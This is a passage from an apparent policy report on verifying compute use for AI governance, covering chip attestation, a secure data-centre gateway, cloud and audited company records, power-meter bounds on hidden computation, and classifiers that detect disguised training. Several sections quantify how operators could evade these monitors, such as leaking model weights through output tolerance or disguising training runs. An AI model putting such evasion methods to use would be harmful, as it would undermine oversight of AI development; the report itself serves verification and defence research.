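Verifiers can use the chip's ordinary counters without transcripts, but the readings need the three protections that Rahman and Tajdari list in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*: a tamper-resistant read path, signed readings and an approved monitoring program. Software alone can't provide these protections on a machine the operator owns.

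*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 proposed hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. Its description of the H100 shows that a chip already on sale includes parts of all three protections.

| Protection | What an H100 already has | What a verifier would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-resistant read path | Counters for operations, memory traffic, links between chips and power | A way to read them that the operator's software can't alter |
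| Signed readings | A key fused into the chip at the factory, and signed reports about the chip's state | Signatures on the power and utilisation readings themselves, each with proof that it is fresh |
| Secure boot of the monitor | Secure boot for the chip's own firmware | The same check on the monitoring program, which runs on the server |

The signed reports are a form of attestation. In general, the verifier sends the chip a random number. The chip combines it with a measurement of its own state, signs the result with its secret key and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the random number shows that the reply isn't a recording of an earlier one. Cloud companies already use this to assure customers that nobody else on a shared machine can read their data. There, the machine's owner usually wants the protection to work, but a treaty verifier would have to assume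 that the owner has the chip on a laboratory bench and is trying to extract the key.

Past attempts to protect programs from a machine's owner are discouraging. Intel's SGX, a protected area inside ordinary processors, was meant to keep even the owner out, but researchers broke it repeatedly. Ansari also notes that the protected mode on NVIDIA's H100 covers one chip at a time, while a large training run uses thousands. NVIDIA has indicated that a later generation would support several chips together.

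A signing method can also become unsafe over time, and if it is fixed in the hardware, the owner has to replace the chip. A verifier that relied on a broken signature could not tell real readings from forged ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, reports that US security agencies and eight large technology companies have urged a rapid move to cryptography that quantum computers can't break.

Ansari considers adapting the existing counters the cheapest option but the weakest against a determined opponent, because engineers designed them for debugging. He would use them for domestic rules, where the provider cooperates. For treaties, he prefers a separate guard processor in a sealed enclosure, similar to the secure processors described earlier. A third design would spread thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip. Ten thousand of them, at 40,000 transistors each, would take up about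 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

None of these designs is close to deployment. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to enter service. He argues that designers should aim for hardware that shows signs of tampering, since no chip can be made impossible to tamper with. That standard is reasonable, but it still requires an inspector to check for those signs.

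A narrower kind of attestation, proving which version of a model is running, may arrive sooner. It looks feasible with current methods, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI. It would help an auditor confirm that a company is using the model it submitted for testing, but it wouldn't rule out a second model being trained on other chips.

The verifier can also compare a chip's readings with an outside instrument. Rahman and Tajdari did this on a small scale, checking the power readings of one desktop computer against a household smart plug during 49 workloads. A falsified power reading would then have to match the meter as well. But a plug can't confirm memory use or clock speed, so trust in those readings would still depend on the chip's own protections.

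### A gateway that neither side has to trust

Another approach is to record what enters and leaves the building and leave the chips alone. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a Secure Gateway Device on every link between a data centre and the outside world. Unlike the network taps described earlier, which copy traffic between servers inside the cluster, the gateway has to stop hidden messages as well as record the open ones.

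The operator worries that the device will leak the operator's secrets, and the verifier worries that the operator has rigged it. Cankaya and colleagues don't rely on a single chip that both sides trust, because a recent survey they cite found no single technique for ruling out sabotage by a capable state during design or manufacture. Their device instead divides the work between the operator's processors and the verifier's, and lets each side monitor the other's. Traffic leaving the data centre goes through four steps.

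1. Two random-number devices, one from each side, commit to a number before either reveals its own. The gateway combines the two, so neither side controls the result.
2. The gateway overwrites the optional parts of each message's addressing information with these random numbers, or with zeros. Otherwise the operator could hide information there.
3. It holds messages for about a hundredth of a second and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing reveals little.
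4. A processor that the verifier trusts hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier.

Glass splitters, which have no software to corrupt, sit on the optical fibres and give the operator and the verifier each a copy of the light signal. The operator can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can confirm that the operator hasn't altered them.

The verifier later picks hashes at random for re-execution in a sealed facility, as it would with the taps inside the cluster. By the earlier formula, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching an operator that had falsified 0.1% of its records. If the declared work accounts for the recorded traffic and the chips' time, the operator could have done little hidden work.

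Most of the running cost is storage. Cankaya and colleagues assume a centre with 100,000 chips that generates 200 million tokens a second and sends each one in a wasteful 200-byte wrapper. The operator would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year, on hard drives costing roughly €22.5 million. That is under 1% of the cost of such a centre, and better packaging could cut the storage cost by a factor of a hundred or more. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

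Hashes can reveal the text they cover if that text is too short. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash every token in the model's vocabulary and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could recover meaningful sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing many messages together.

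The biggest leak is through the model's own answers. When an auditor repeats a computation, tiny numerical differences can change the output, so the check has to tolerate some variation. An operator can hide information within that tolerance, at about 0.1 bits per token. This is very little for one conversation, but a centre with 200,000 chips running at full capacity would leak about 40 million bits a second, which could send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. By comparison, an operator who disguised messages as hardware failures could send about 1,000 bits a day and would need about 20 million years to send out the same model.

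For now, the gateway would not keep a hidden model inside a large, busy data centre. It could if inference became exactly repeatable, and there has been real progress towards this. Cankaya and colleagues point to software released in 2026 by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which gives identical results however the operator groups users' requests. It reportedly does so with little loss of speed. If operators had to use such software and log the conditions of each computation, the tolerance could shrink towards zero.

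Even with a perfect gateway, an operator could secretly train a model and use it inside the building, and a short answer sent out might be valuable enough to justify this. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest additional taps inside the cluster. They also assume that the gateway is the only way out, so someone has to guard the building against radio transmitters and signals sent through the power lines. They have only simulated the device in software, at about 39 million bits a second, while a single typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Other engineers have built the main components at that speed, but nobody has yet combined them and tested the result against a hostile operator.

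For the same reasons, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on MIRI's website, makes network taps the default source of evidence and uses seals and signing keys only alongside other defences.

### What cloud companies already know

Cloud records are the most readily available source. Providers already log chip type, the layout of the network between chips, power draw and network traffic, in addition to the chip-hours they bill for. Ansari rates this evidence as usable today. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, also assume that providers can collect what a regulator would need.

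Chip-hours are particularly useful for ruling out large training runs. At the 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours. A customer who has rented only 10 million H100-hours can't have performed more than 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit numbers, even if every chip ran at its full rated speed.

An invoice is hard to falsify when buyer and seller are independent, because the buyer loses money if it is too high and the seller loses money if it is too low. If they are the same company, or a government can give both orders, that protection disappears and the invoice is only the operator's own statement. Companies that own their chips may have no invoices.

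A 2024 proposal by Lennart Heim and co-authors would use cloud providers' position between customer and regulator to make them record keepers and enforcers. Providers can already enforce rules by suspending a customer. According to Ansari, Heim and co-authors considered record-keeping "highly feasible" but thought providers could not yet verify a workload in detail without seeing the customer's code or data. A provider might recognise training from power and network patterns, but that is a separate problem with its own error rates.

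The records also have to identify the customer. Under the know-your-customer scheme mentioned earlier, a provider would find out who owns and runs the company renting the chips and what it wants them for. It would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reached a set fraction of the legal threshold. A customer could still avoid the warning by splitting a training run among several providers or names.

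The United States briefly moved towards such duties. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which called for reports on training runs above 10^26 FLOP and on clusters capable of more than 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s. Cloud companies were to verify foreign customers' identities and report when those customers trained large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

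The main duties now in force fall on developers. The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP to publish safety information and report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million. Both laws rely on figures that the developers supply. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical way to check such figures. Cloud companies already hold records that could provide a first check, so the main thing missing is a legal duty to share them.

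### Audited company logs

In the newest proposal, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that AI companies should regularly publish how they divide all their compute, including chips they own, among different uses, and that outside auditors should check the figures. He wants this mainly so that companies can show they are slowing down. He thinks a company could evade nearly any limit on AI research by doing the restricted work on computers that nobody effectively monitors.

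A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) set out how such disclosures might work. Each company would keep a database of every workload on its chips, with the chip type, the hours and the person or account responsible. Entries for research jobs would include the code and datasets. Entries for inference would include the model, the number of tokens and, unless the customer had a no-retention agreement, the conversation. Entries would link to one another so that an auditor could see which AI agent had started which job.

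The company would convert all its chip-hours into a common unit, and AI classifiers and staff would sort the work into categories. Any research that makes AI more capable would count as capabilities work, even if it also improved safety. In Dean and Larsen's invented example, 66% of a company's compute goes to capabilities before a slowdown and 20% during one. About every two weeks, the company would publish the totals and an estimated error rate. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects that it had not classed as capabilities work, picked at random with odds proportional to their compute. An outside auditor would then verify the disclosure.

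The log has to account for every chip-hour, so a company can't hide a training run by leaving it out. It would have to record those hours as other work or use chips that aren't in the database. This is an advantage over rules that require only a list of large runs.

Dean and Larsen still judge the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown. A company that has agreed to hold back while its rivals watch has a strong motive to cheat, and they list seven ways it might. They worry most about two that require no outright lie. The company could move work to outside computers that the disclosure doesn't cover, or it could gradually stretch the definition of research that doesn't add to capabilities. Executives might also deceive the auditor, or staff might deceive the executives.

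Dean and Larsen would make companies state explicitly that they had not used those two loopholes, first in the safety framework that SB 53 requires and later in financial disclosures, where a false statement carries real liability. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check their own figures much more carefully. They also argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even when a company is under heavy pressure to cheat.

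No company has yet tested that estimate in a real audit. Larsen and Dean (2026), a blog post introducing the same proposal, says that it was published quickly and that its authors aren't very confident in any given detail. Whether 6% is accurate enough depends on the rule. If it means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that appeared to meet a 15% cap on capabilities work might really be using 21%, which would still be a large cut from 66%. But for a company with a million H100s running at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, 6% of a year's compute is about 7.6 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for more than seven training runs of 10^26 FLOP. An audit this accurate could therefore show that a company had shifted most of its effort away from capabilities work, but not that it had obeyed a limit on individual runs.

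### What would settle it

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about computation in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. States would need purpose-built hardware and a data centre that both sides had checked. The forecast depends on assumptions that engineers can test.

The most useful evidence about chips would come from an open test in which laboratories try to forge their readings. A manufacturer could build a chip that signs its own power and utilisation readings and give copies to several well-funded laboratories. If they succeeded, the important results would be how much the forgery cost and whether an inspector could detect the tampering afterwards. A cheap forgery that left no trace would rule out signed readings as evidence against a state, though a regulator could still use them with cloud companies that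 cooperate.

The gateway could first be tested with one inference server, one gateway and one verification server, which Cankaya and colleagues think would represent the full system fairly well. A hostile team could then try to get data out while the researchers measure the leak in bits per token. At the currently estimated rate of 0.1 bits per token, a model could be leaked from a large centre in days. If exact repetition cut the rate to 0.00001 bits per token, leaking the same model would take about 60 years.

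Company logs need a blind trial, in which a company secretly runs a known amount of mislabelled work, some of it on outside computers, and sees how much the auditors find. A regulator could test cloud records even sooner, because it would only need to compare the chip-hours a provider billed with the training compute its customer declared for the same period.

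## Can a power meter show how much computation ran?

A verifier with its own power meter doesn't have to worry that the operator has forged the readings, but it still has to work out how many operations the chips performed with the electricity. In 2025, Baker and colleagues sketched a method of recording the chips' power over time and multiplying it by the number of operations they perform per unit of energy. They also warned that there is "no simple way" to deduce a chip's rate of computation. Depending on the work and how well engineers have tuned it, a chip may use anywhere from less than 1% to around 90% of its capacity.

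*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, by Tom Kimpson, Mauricio Baker and Emlyn Graham, estimates how much computation an operator could add before its electricity use became too high for the work it had declared. Extra checks and assumptions could reduce that amount to about 6% of the capacity of an NVIDIA A100 chip, but only if the verifier can also establish the chip's clock speed. The analysis uses only total energy. The pattern of power over time may help answer the separate question of whether the work was training.

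### Why energy does not fix the number of operations

The starting point is a simple model of a chip's power:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

Overhead is the power a chip draws regardless of how much it computes, for example through leakage current. A verifier could get the rate of computation by subtracting the overhead from the measured power and dividing the result by the energy per operation, if it knew both values. But both vary, and the operator influences them.

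A chip's circuits use energy mainly when they switch between 0 and 1. The energy per operation therefore depends on how much circuitry an operation switches, and on the voltage. Four things matter:

- **Number format.** Multiplying two 32-bit numbers switches far more circuitry than multiplying two 8-bit numbers.
- **The numbers themselves.** Fewer bits change when a chip multiplies similar numbers over and over than when it multiplies random ones.
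- **Where the data sits.** Fetching a number from distant memory takes more energy than reusing one that is already close by.
- **Voltage.** Each switch takes energy proportional to the square of the voltage, and a chip needs a higher voltage to run at a higher clock speed.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured how number format, data and memory location affect energy per operation on an A100. They ran the same matrix multiplication, for which they could calculate the exact number of operations, in 60 combinations of the three. Changing the format altered the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, changing the data by 1.88, and changing the memory location by only 1.04. (Location would probably matter more in programs that spend more of their time fetching data.) They couldn't vary the clock speed because their computing cluster didn't allow it. They used physics to estimate the effect of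 voltage. If voltage can move about 10% either way, energy per operation changes by a factor of (1.1 ÷ 0.9)², or about 1.5.

Across all 60 combinations, an operation took between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a 25-fold range. Confirming that the declared work used 16-bit numbers narrows this to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. But a chip that puts 220 watts into computation could still be running anywhere from 100 trillion operations per second (at 2.19 picojoules each) to 200 trillion (at 1.10) with the same meter reading.

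Bhalachandra and colleagues found a similar effect in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022). They multiplied matrices of the same size on an A100, filling them first with a fixed value and then with random values. The random values raised the power by 67% and slowed the work by about 4%, so each operation took roughly 1.7 times as much energy. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reviews this and later work, including a 2024 study that found differences of nearly 40% on an A100 and repeated some of its tests on three other NVIDIA GPU models.

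Better-engineered code can have the same effect as different data, even when nobody is trying to hide anything. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Joule is FLOP*, studied NVIDIA's newer B200, which reaches its power limit of about 1,000 watts during heavy matrix arithmetic and slows its clock to stay within it. They wrote a program that moves less data around the chip than NVIDIA's best program. It used 381 millijoules for the same 8-bit multiplication, compared with 403 for NVIDIA's, and finished about 5% sooner. A meter would have shown roughly 1,000 watts for both programs, although one was computing faster.

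The operation count also depends on whether repeated calculations are included. Training programs often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. A meter registers the energy used for both calculations, but the formula based on parameters and tokens counts only one. An honest operator's chips may therefore perform more operations than the declared training run seems to require.

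### How much a reading could hide

To turn this uncertainty into a limit on hidden work, Kimpson, Baker and Graham make two assumptions in the verifier's favour. The meter is perfect, and the declared work really ran in the declared number format, which the verifier would have to confirm by re-execution or in some other way. The energy a chip uses over a period of *T* seconds is then the sum of three parts:

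total energy = energy for declared work + energy for hidden work + overhead energy

The verifier knows only the total. Hidden work can only add to it, so the verifier has grounds for suspicion only if the total exceeds the most that honest work could have used. To avoid accusing honest operators, it must set that ceiling for declared work at its most expensive and overhead at its highest. If the declared work was actually cheap and the overhead low, some energy below the ceiling is left over:

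spare energy = (*r*max − *r*min) × *D* + Δ*P* × *T*

Here *D* is the number of declared operations, *r*max and *r*min are the highest and lowest energy one declared operation could take, and Δ*P* is the width of the range of possible overhead power. Dividing the spare energy by *c*, the least energy a hidden operation could take, gives the largest number of hidden operations that could have run.

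The researchers express this number as a share of what the chip could do in the same period at its rated speed, *F*, in the declared number format. They call the share β. If energy were the only constraint, it would be

β = *s* × *h* + *b*

- *h* is the share of the chip's rated capacity that the declared work uses.
- *s* is (*r*max − *r*min) ÷ *c*, the uncertainty about the energy of one declared operation, converted into hidden operations.
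- *b* is Δ*P* ÷ (*c* × *F*), the uncertainty about overhead, converted into a share of capacity.

Hidden work also needs time on the chip. The declared work takes up at least a share *h* of the period, which leaves at most 1 − *h*. The hidden work may use a number format in which the chip is faster, so the free time is multiplied by γ, the chip's rated speed in the hidden format divided by its rated speed in the declared one. Hidden work has to fit within both limits:

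β(*h*) = min(*s* × *h* + *b*, (1 − *h*) × γ)

A larger amount of declared work provides more cover, because more of the energy is uncertain, but leaves less time. The verifier doesn't choose *h*, so it has to plan for the worst case. That is the point where the two limits are equal, provided that *b* is smaller than γ:

worst-case *h* = (γ − *b*) ÷ (*s* + γ)

worst-case β = γ × (*s* + *b*) ÷ (*s* + γ)

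### The figures for an A100

The declared work in the main example uses 16-bit numbers, so *r*min and *r*max are 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. The hidden work uses 8-bit integers, which take the least energy per operation of any arithmetic on the A100. To measure that energy, Kimpson, Baker and Graham added increasing amounts of 8-bit work to a fixed ten-second test and recorded how much the total energy rose. This gave a lower limit of 0.51 picojoules per operation.

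They also measured the chip's overhead in several idle states, from a cold start to the moments after heavy work. With a 5% allowance for measurement error, it ranged from 59.8 to 101.0 watts, a width of 41.2. NVIDIA rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second in 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion in 8-bit integers, so γ is 2. Then:

*s* = (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 2.14

*b* = 41.2 ÷ (0.51 × 10^−12 × 312 × 10^12) ≈ 0.26

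worst-case *h* = (2 − 0.26) ÷ (2.14 + 2) ≈ 0.42

worst-case β = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) ÷ (2.14 + 2) ≈ 1.16

A value above 1 means that the reading can't rule out more hidden operations than the chip could have performed by doing only 16-bit work at full speed for the whole period. This is possible because the hidden operations are 8-bit, which run twice as fast. The declared work leaves 58% of the time free, so the hidden operations could reach 0.58 × 2 = 1.16 times that 16-bit maximum. Over a week on one A100, that is about 2.2 × 10^20 operations.

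The worst case, 42% utilisation, is also within the normal range. Meta reported 38–43% when it trained Llama 3, so a verifier can't dismiss 42% as unrealistic.

The 1.16 figure is an upper bound. It assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work are all as favourable to the operator as possible at the same time, which perhaps no program could achieve. It also uses NVIDIA's rated speeds, and would fall to 0.91 with the speeds that the researchers' own programs reached. In a demonstration, the researchers hid computation equal to at least 0.41 of the chip's capacity while staying below the energy ceiling. For an A100 whose operator has proved its number format, the most computation the operator can hide from a power meter is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16, and even the lower figure is too large for a verifier to rely on the meter alone.

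### What further checks would add

A verifier can lower the bound by learning more about the quantities in the formula, or by making assumptions about them. The table lists, in order, the cases that Kimpson, Baker and Graham work through. Each row keeps the checks and conditions of the rows above it.

| Check or assumption | What it changes | Worst-case β | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the declared number format | Declared operations take 1.10–2.19 picojoules | 1.16 | The declared work really ran in that format |
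| Observe clock speed and memory use | Removes two sources of variation | No figure | No deployable method exists |
| Re-execute the declared work | The uncertainty of 1.09 picojoules falls to 0.05 | 0.34 | The verifier knows the operator's clock speed, and its own chips behave almost identically |
| Assume that hidden work resembles measured AI computation | The lowest cost of a hidden operation rises from 0.51 to 2.53 picojoules | 0.071 | The operator has no cheaper way to do useful hidden work |
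| Assume that the chip was busy throughout | The overhead range narrows from 41.2 to 31.3 watts | 0.059 | The chip was never in a cold, idle state |

Re-execution removes the uncertainty about the operator's data, but not the uncertainty from differences between chips. Three more A100s gave results within 2–3% of each other, so the researchers assume a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation. They haven't measured the difference between chips of different designs. If it were 0.2 picojoules, the bound would be about 0.54.

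This assumes that the verifier re-runs the work at the same clock speed the operator used. At a different speed, the voltage would differ, and the verifier's estimate of the energy per operation could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5. The bound would then stay at around 1, hardly better than before re-execution.

A verifier might learn the clock speed in three ways. The chip could sign its own clock readings, the data centre could lock its chips to an agreed speed, or an antenna beside the rack could pick up the faint radio signal from the chip's switching circuits. None of these methods is ready for use. The researchers give no figure for this step, partly for that reason and partly because they couldn't measure the effect of voltage themselves.

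The largest proportional drop, from 0.34 to 0.071, comes from an assumption about the operator, not from anything the verifier can observe. The figure of 0.51 picojoules came from multiplying zeros, which is not useful computation. To get a more realistic figure, the researchers converted one layer of a trained language model, Pythia-6.9B, to 8-bit numbers and ran it on real text. It used about 2.5 and 3.2 picojoules per operation in two configurations. They present this as a case study, since two configurations can't show that all useful computation needs that much energy. A treaty partner would therefore be unwise to treat 0.071 as a guarantee.

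The last step is better supported, because a chip that works through the whole period can't have the same overhead as one that hasn't started a program. But overhead still accounts for about 70% of the remaining 0.059. A trusted direct measurement of overhead would lower the bound to 0.030.

Six per cent of a large cluster is still a lot of computation. Suppose that the same share applied to the 100,000 H100s in the earlier example, which nobody has shown. At their rated speed in 16-bit numbers, the hidden work could reach

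0.059 × 100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 ≈ 5.8 × 10^18 operations per second

and would pass 10^26 operations in about 200 days. At a bound of 0.34, it would take about 34 days.

### Training in smaller number formats

The researchers think secret training of a frontier model would very probably have to use 16-bit numbers, and they judge that training one in 8-bit integers isn't viable. If the hidden work must use 16-bit numbers, the bound falls from 1.16 to 0.66 without re-execution, and from 0.34 to 0.23 with it.

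Recent progress in training with small floating-point numbers makes this assumption less safe. Floating-point formats can cover a much wider range of values than integers of the same size. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), NVIDIA trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in a 4-bit floating-point format. Its error stayed close to that of a version trained in 8-bit floating point. By the usual formula, that run took about 7 × 10^23 operations, not far below the limit of 10^24 in MIRI's draft treaty. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares methods for 4-bit training, but it covers only medium-sized models and doesn't establish whether its conclusions hold for larger production runs.

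Newer chips also change γ, though not always in the operator's favour. According to *FP8 is All You Need (Part 2)* (2026), NVIDIA's B300 performs only 167 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second, compared with 2,500 trillion in 16-bit floating point. An operator hiding integer work, the case that produced the A100's headline figure, would therefore have far less capacity on that chip. But 4-bit floating point has become much faster. For a planned installation of 40,000 of its Rubin chips, NVIDIA lists 1.4 × 10^21 operations per second for 4-bit training and 1.6 × 10^20 in 16-bit, which makes γ 8.75.

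Putting that value into the formula and leaving the A100's *s* and *b* unchanged gives

8.75 × (2.14 + 0.26) ÷ (2.14 + 8.75) ≈ 1.9

This is only an illustration, because Rubin's energy use and overhead will differ from the A100's, and a 4-bit operation should take less energy than a 16-bit one. But it shows why a verifier can't apply the A100 figures to newer hardware.

### From one chip to a data centre

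The A100 study measured single chips and read their energy use from each chip's own counter, for which NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure. That was reasonable in a laboratory where nobody was cheating, but a real verifier would use an external meter. Such a meter would also register cooling and power-conversion losses, which would widen the range of possible overhead and raise the bound. Kimpson later clamped a current probe to a chip's power cable, but this didn't supply the missing external power measurement because the probe didn't record voltage.

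Moving the meter further from the chips makes the problem harder. Baker and colleagues point out that the verifier must then estimate and subtract the power used by ordinary processors, network equipment and cooling, and each estimate has its own error. Metering every chip would avoid this, but might mean redesigning servers and installing thousands of devices. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025), which measured the power of a server with eight H100s, notes that researchers understand the energy use of single chips well but not that of whole servers and clusters.

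No one has a version of the formula for a whole facility either. Multiplying the result for one chip by the number of chips wouldn't work, because each chip has its own *h* and the operator decides how to divide the declared work among them.

Better models of energy use would help, up to a point. Liu and colleagues compared several ways to predict a program's energy use on the B200. Assuming a fixed energy per operation gave an average error of 5.9% and a worst error of 25%. Their own model had an average error of only 0.69%, but it required calibration for each card and kind of data, as well as counts of events inside the chip, such as how much data moved between parts of memory. A verifier couldn't trust the operator to supply those counts, but it might collect its own while re-executing the declared work.

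Baker and colleagues also describe a less ambitious use for the meter, which is to count each chip's active hours for the kind of compute accounting described earlier. The verifier then doesn't need to know how much energy an operation uses, but it must guess how efficiently the operator ran its declared work. If the verifier assumes 50% utilisation and an honest operator managed 40%, a fifth of the chip-hours will look unexplained. The verifier could assume a lower figure to avoid such false alarms, but an operator that ran its declared work more efficiently than that could hide undeclared work in the spare hours.

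The most useful next experiment would repeat the A100 measurements with the clock locked at a series of known speeds and an external meter in place of the chip's counter. Researchers could then extend it to a newer chip running 4-bit work, and to a full server. A separate test would have to show whether an antenna can measure one chip's clock speed in a rack full of others while the operator tries to interfere. If it can, inspectors could calculate the voltage from the chip's known relationship between voltage and clock speed, and re-execution would be worth doing. If no method can establish the clock speed, total energy will remain a weak check on the amount of computation, however accurate the meter is.

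## Can remote signals tell training from permitted work?

Total energy is a poor measure of how many operations ran, but changes in power over time may still show what kind of work the chips were doing. Three studies from 2026 tested whether a monitor can tell training from inference. One used the chip's own counters, one used a probe on a single chip's power cable, and one used a simulated meter on a whole building. All three methods recognised ordinary training well and caught most attempts to disguise it. The results are much less certain to hold for a real data centre, partly because operators are now installing equipment that smooths their power use for the sake of the electricity grid.

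### The mark that training leaves

Training and inference both start with a forward pass, but only training follows it with a backward pass. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded the power draw of individual chips ten times a second during 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 inference runs. The forward pass shows up as a short burst of high power, and the backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation, as a longer, more uneven stretch.

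The optimiser update follows the backward pass and changes the model's parameters. During this step the chip mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so it does less arithmetic and draws less power. Gargiulo and Kulp found that this low-power period was the clearest sign of training on a single chip.

Training on a large cluster alternates between computing and communicating, which makes its power draw swing. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA note in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* that these swings keep growing. According to *EasyRider* (2026), an H100's power draw can fall by 80% within milliseconds when communication begins. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) reports that the cycle typically repeats about once per second, or at 1 hertz (Hz), and that computing takes up 55–80% of each cycle.

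The rhythm can be strong enough to reach the public grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) describes a year of recordings by Dominion, a Virginia utility, that contained a regular swing at about 0.40 Hz. Engineers first took it for a grid stability problem, but data centre workloads caused it.

### Nine counters, read once a second

For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari ran 162 programs 1,404 times on nine types of NVIDIA chip, from a laptop card to the B200. They trained models in 867 of the runs and used finished models in 352. The other 185 runs covered work such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. In 421 of the training runs, they tried to disguise the training as something else.

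They divided the readings into overlapping 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as the average power and how much it varied. A random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees, then classified each window. The variation over time was essential. In a separate test on an H100, 101 of 286 non-training set-ups had the same balance of arithmetic and memory traffic as training, so a monitor using only this balance could not have told them apart from training.

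The classifier labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. It identified 98.9% of the windows that came from AI training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Rahman and Tajdari never used windows from the same run to both fit and test it, but the fitting data usually included other runs with the same disguise as the test run. The 98.2% figure therefore doesn't show how accurate the classifier would be on a new disguise.

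To estimate this, they used leave-one-strategy-out testing. They sorted their disguises into 20 families, trained the classifier on ordinary work and 19 of the families, and tested it on the remaining one, repeating the process until each family had been left out once. Average detection was 92.2% across all 20 families and 95.2% across the 18 whose designers had no inside knowledge of the classifier.

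The designers of the other two families had studied the inner workings of an earlier version of the classifier, and their best disguise evaded that version 94% of the time. Rahman and Tajdari retrained the classifier on everything except the family under test. It then caught 87% of one family and 43% of the other, the lowest rate for any of the 20 families. The next lowest rate, 59%, was for a family designed without that knowledge.

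Rahman and Tajdari compare this to a developer stealing the regulator's classifier, which they call a disaster scenario. Under a treaty it might be normal, because a host state that wants to check what a monitor collects will ask to inspect the monitor, and may learn how its classifier works. The 43% figure is therefore a better guide to how the counters would perform between rival states, while the higher averages are more relevant to a cloud company monitoring its customers.

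The results for several chips working together are more encouraging. On servers with up to eight chips, the classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that it had not seen before. The researchers think the traffic between chips gives the monitor extra evidence. The classifier also transferred well to new hardware, with accuracy above 99% on ordinary work for a chip model left out of the training data.

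Eight chips are still very few compared with the tens of thousands in a frontier run, and the study covered only NVIDIA hardware. It also left out inference for many users at once, which is the main permitted work of a commercial data centre. The disguises all used a standard programming framework, so an operator able to write low-level chip code might disguise training better.

Rahman and Tajdari used a smart plug to check the chip's power counter, but a verifier with both instruments could also detect some disguises. These disguises put a heavy load on the computer's ordinary processor, which the chip's counters don't measure. The computer then drew 180–230 watts more than the chip's counter showed, compared with 68–80 watts more during ordinary AI and scientific work.

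### A probe on one chip's cable

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped their current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and made 1,610 recordings, each five seconds long. Of these, 930 captured ordinary work by 17 openly available language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. The other 680 captured work disguised in four ways.

Another random forest sorted the ordinary recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even though the researchers tested it on language models that were not in its training data. Always guessing the most common class would have been right 55% of the time. Accuracy was still about 95% when the researchers kept only one in 256 of the probe's samples, so a slower and cheaper instrument might be good enough.

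Gargiulo and Kulp also tested each disguise on a classifier trained without that disguise. Detection was at least 99% for three of the four disguises. For the fourth, the 95% interval was 48% to 88%, based on the differences between the 17 models. They then added a rule that checks directly for the brief dip in current during the optimiser update, which raised detection of the hardest disguise to at least 98%.

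The improvement is real, but the researchers designed the rule after studying the disguise it was meant to catch, so the result doesn't show how the system would handle a new one. They also chose the rule's threshold so that it caused no extra false alarms on their ordinary recordings. When they chose the threshold using some recordings and tested it on others, the rule caused a few extra false alarms.

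Disguises also slowed training. On the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report slowdowns, training tokens processed per second fell by 28% to 69%. Finishing the same training would therefore take about 1.4 to 3.2 times as much chip time. For the hardest disguise, the loss in speed ranged from 34% to 69%.

The study provides less evidence about false alarms in a commercial service. Its inference recordings include only forward passes over batches of text, not the word-by-word generation that takes up much of a chatbot's time. The chip also worked alone, with no communication phase, so the results don't show how a cluster alternates between computation and communication.

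### A meter on the whole building

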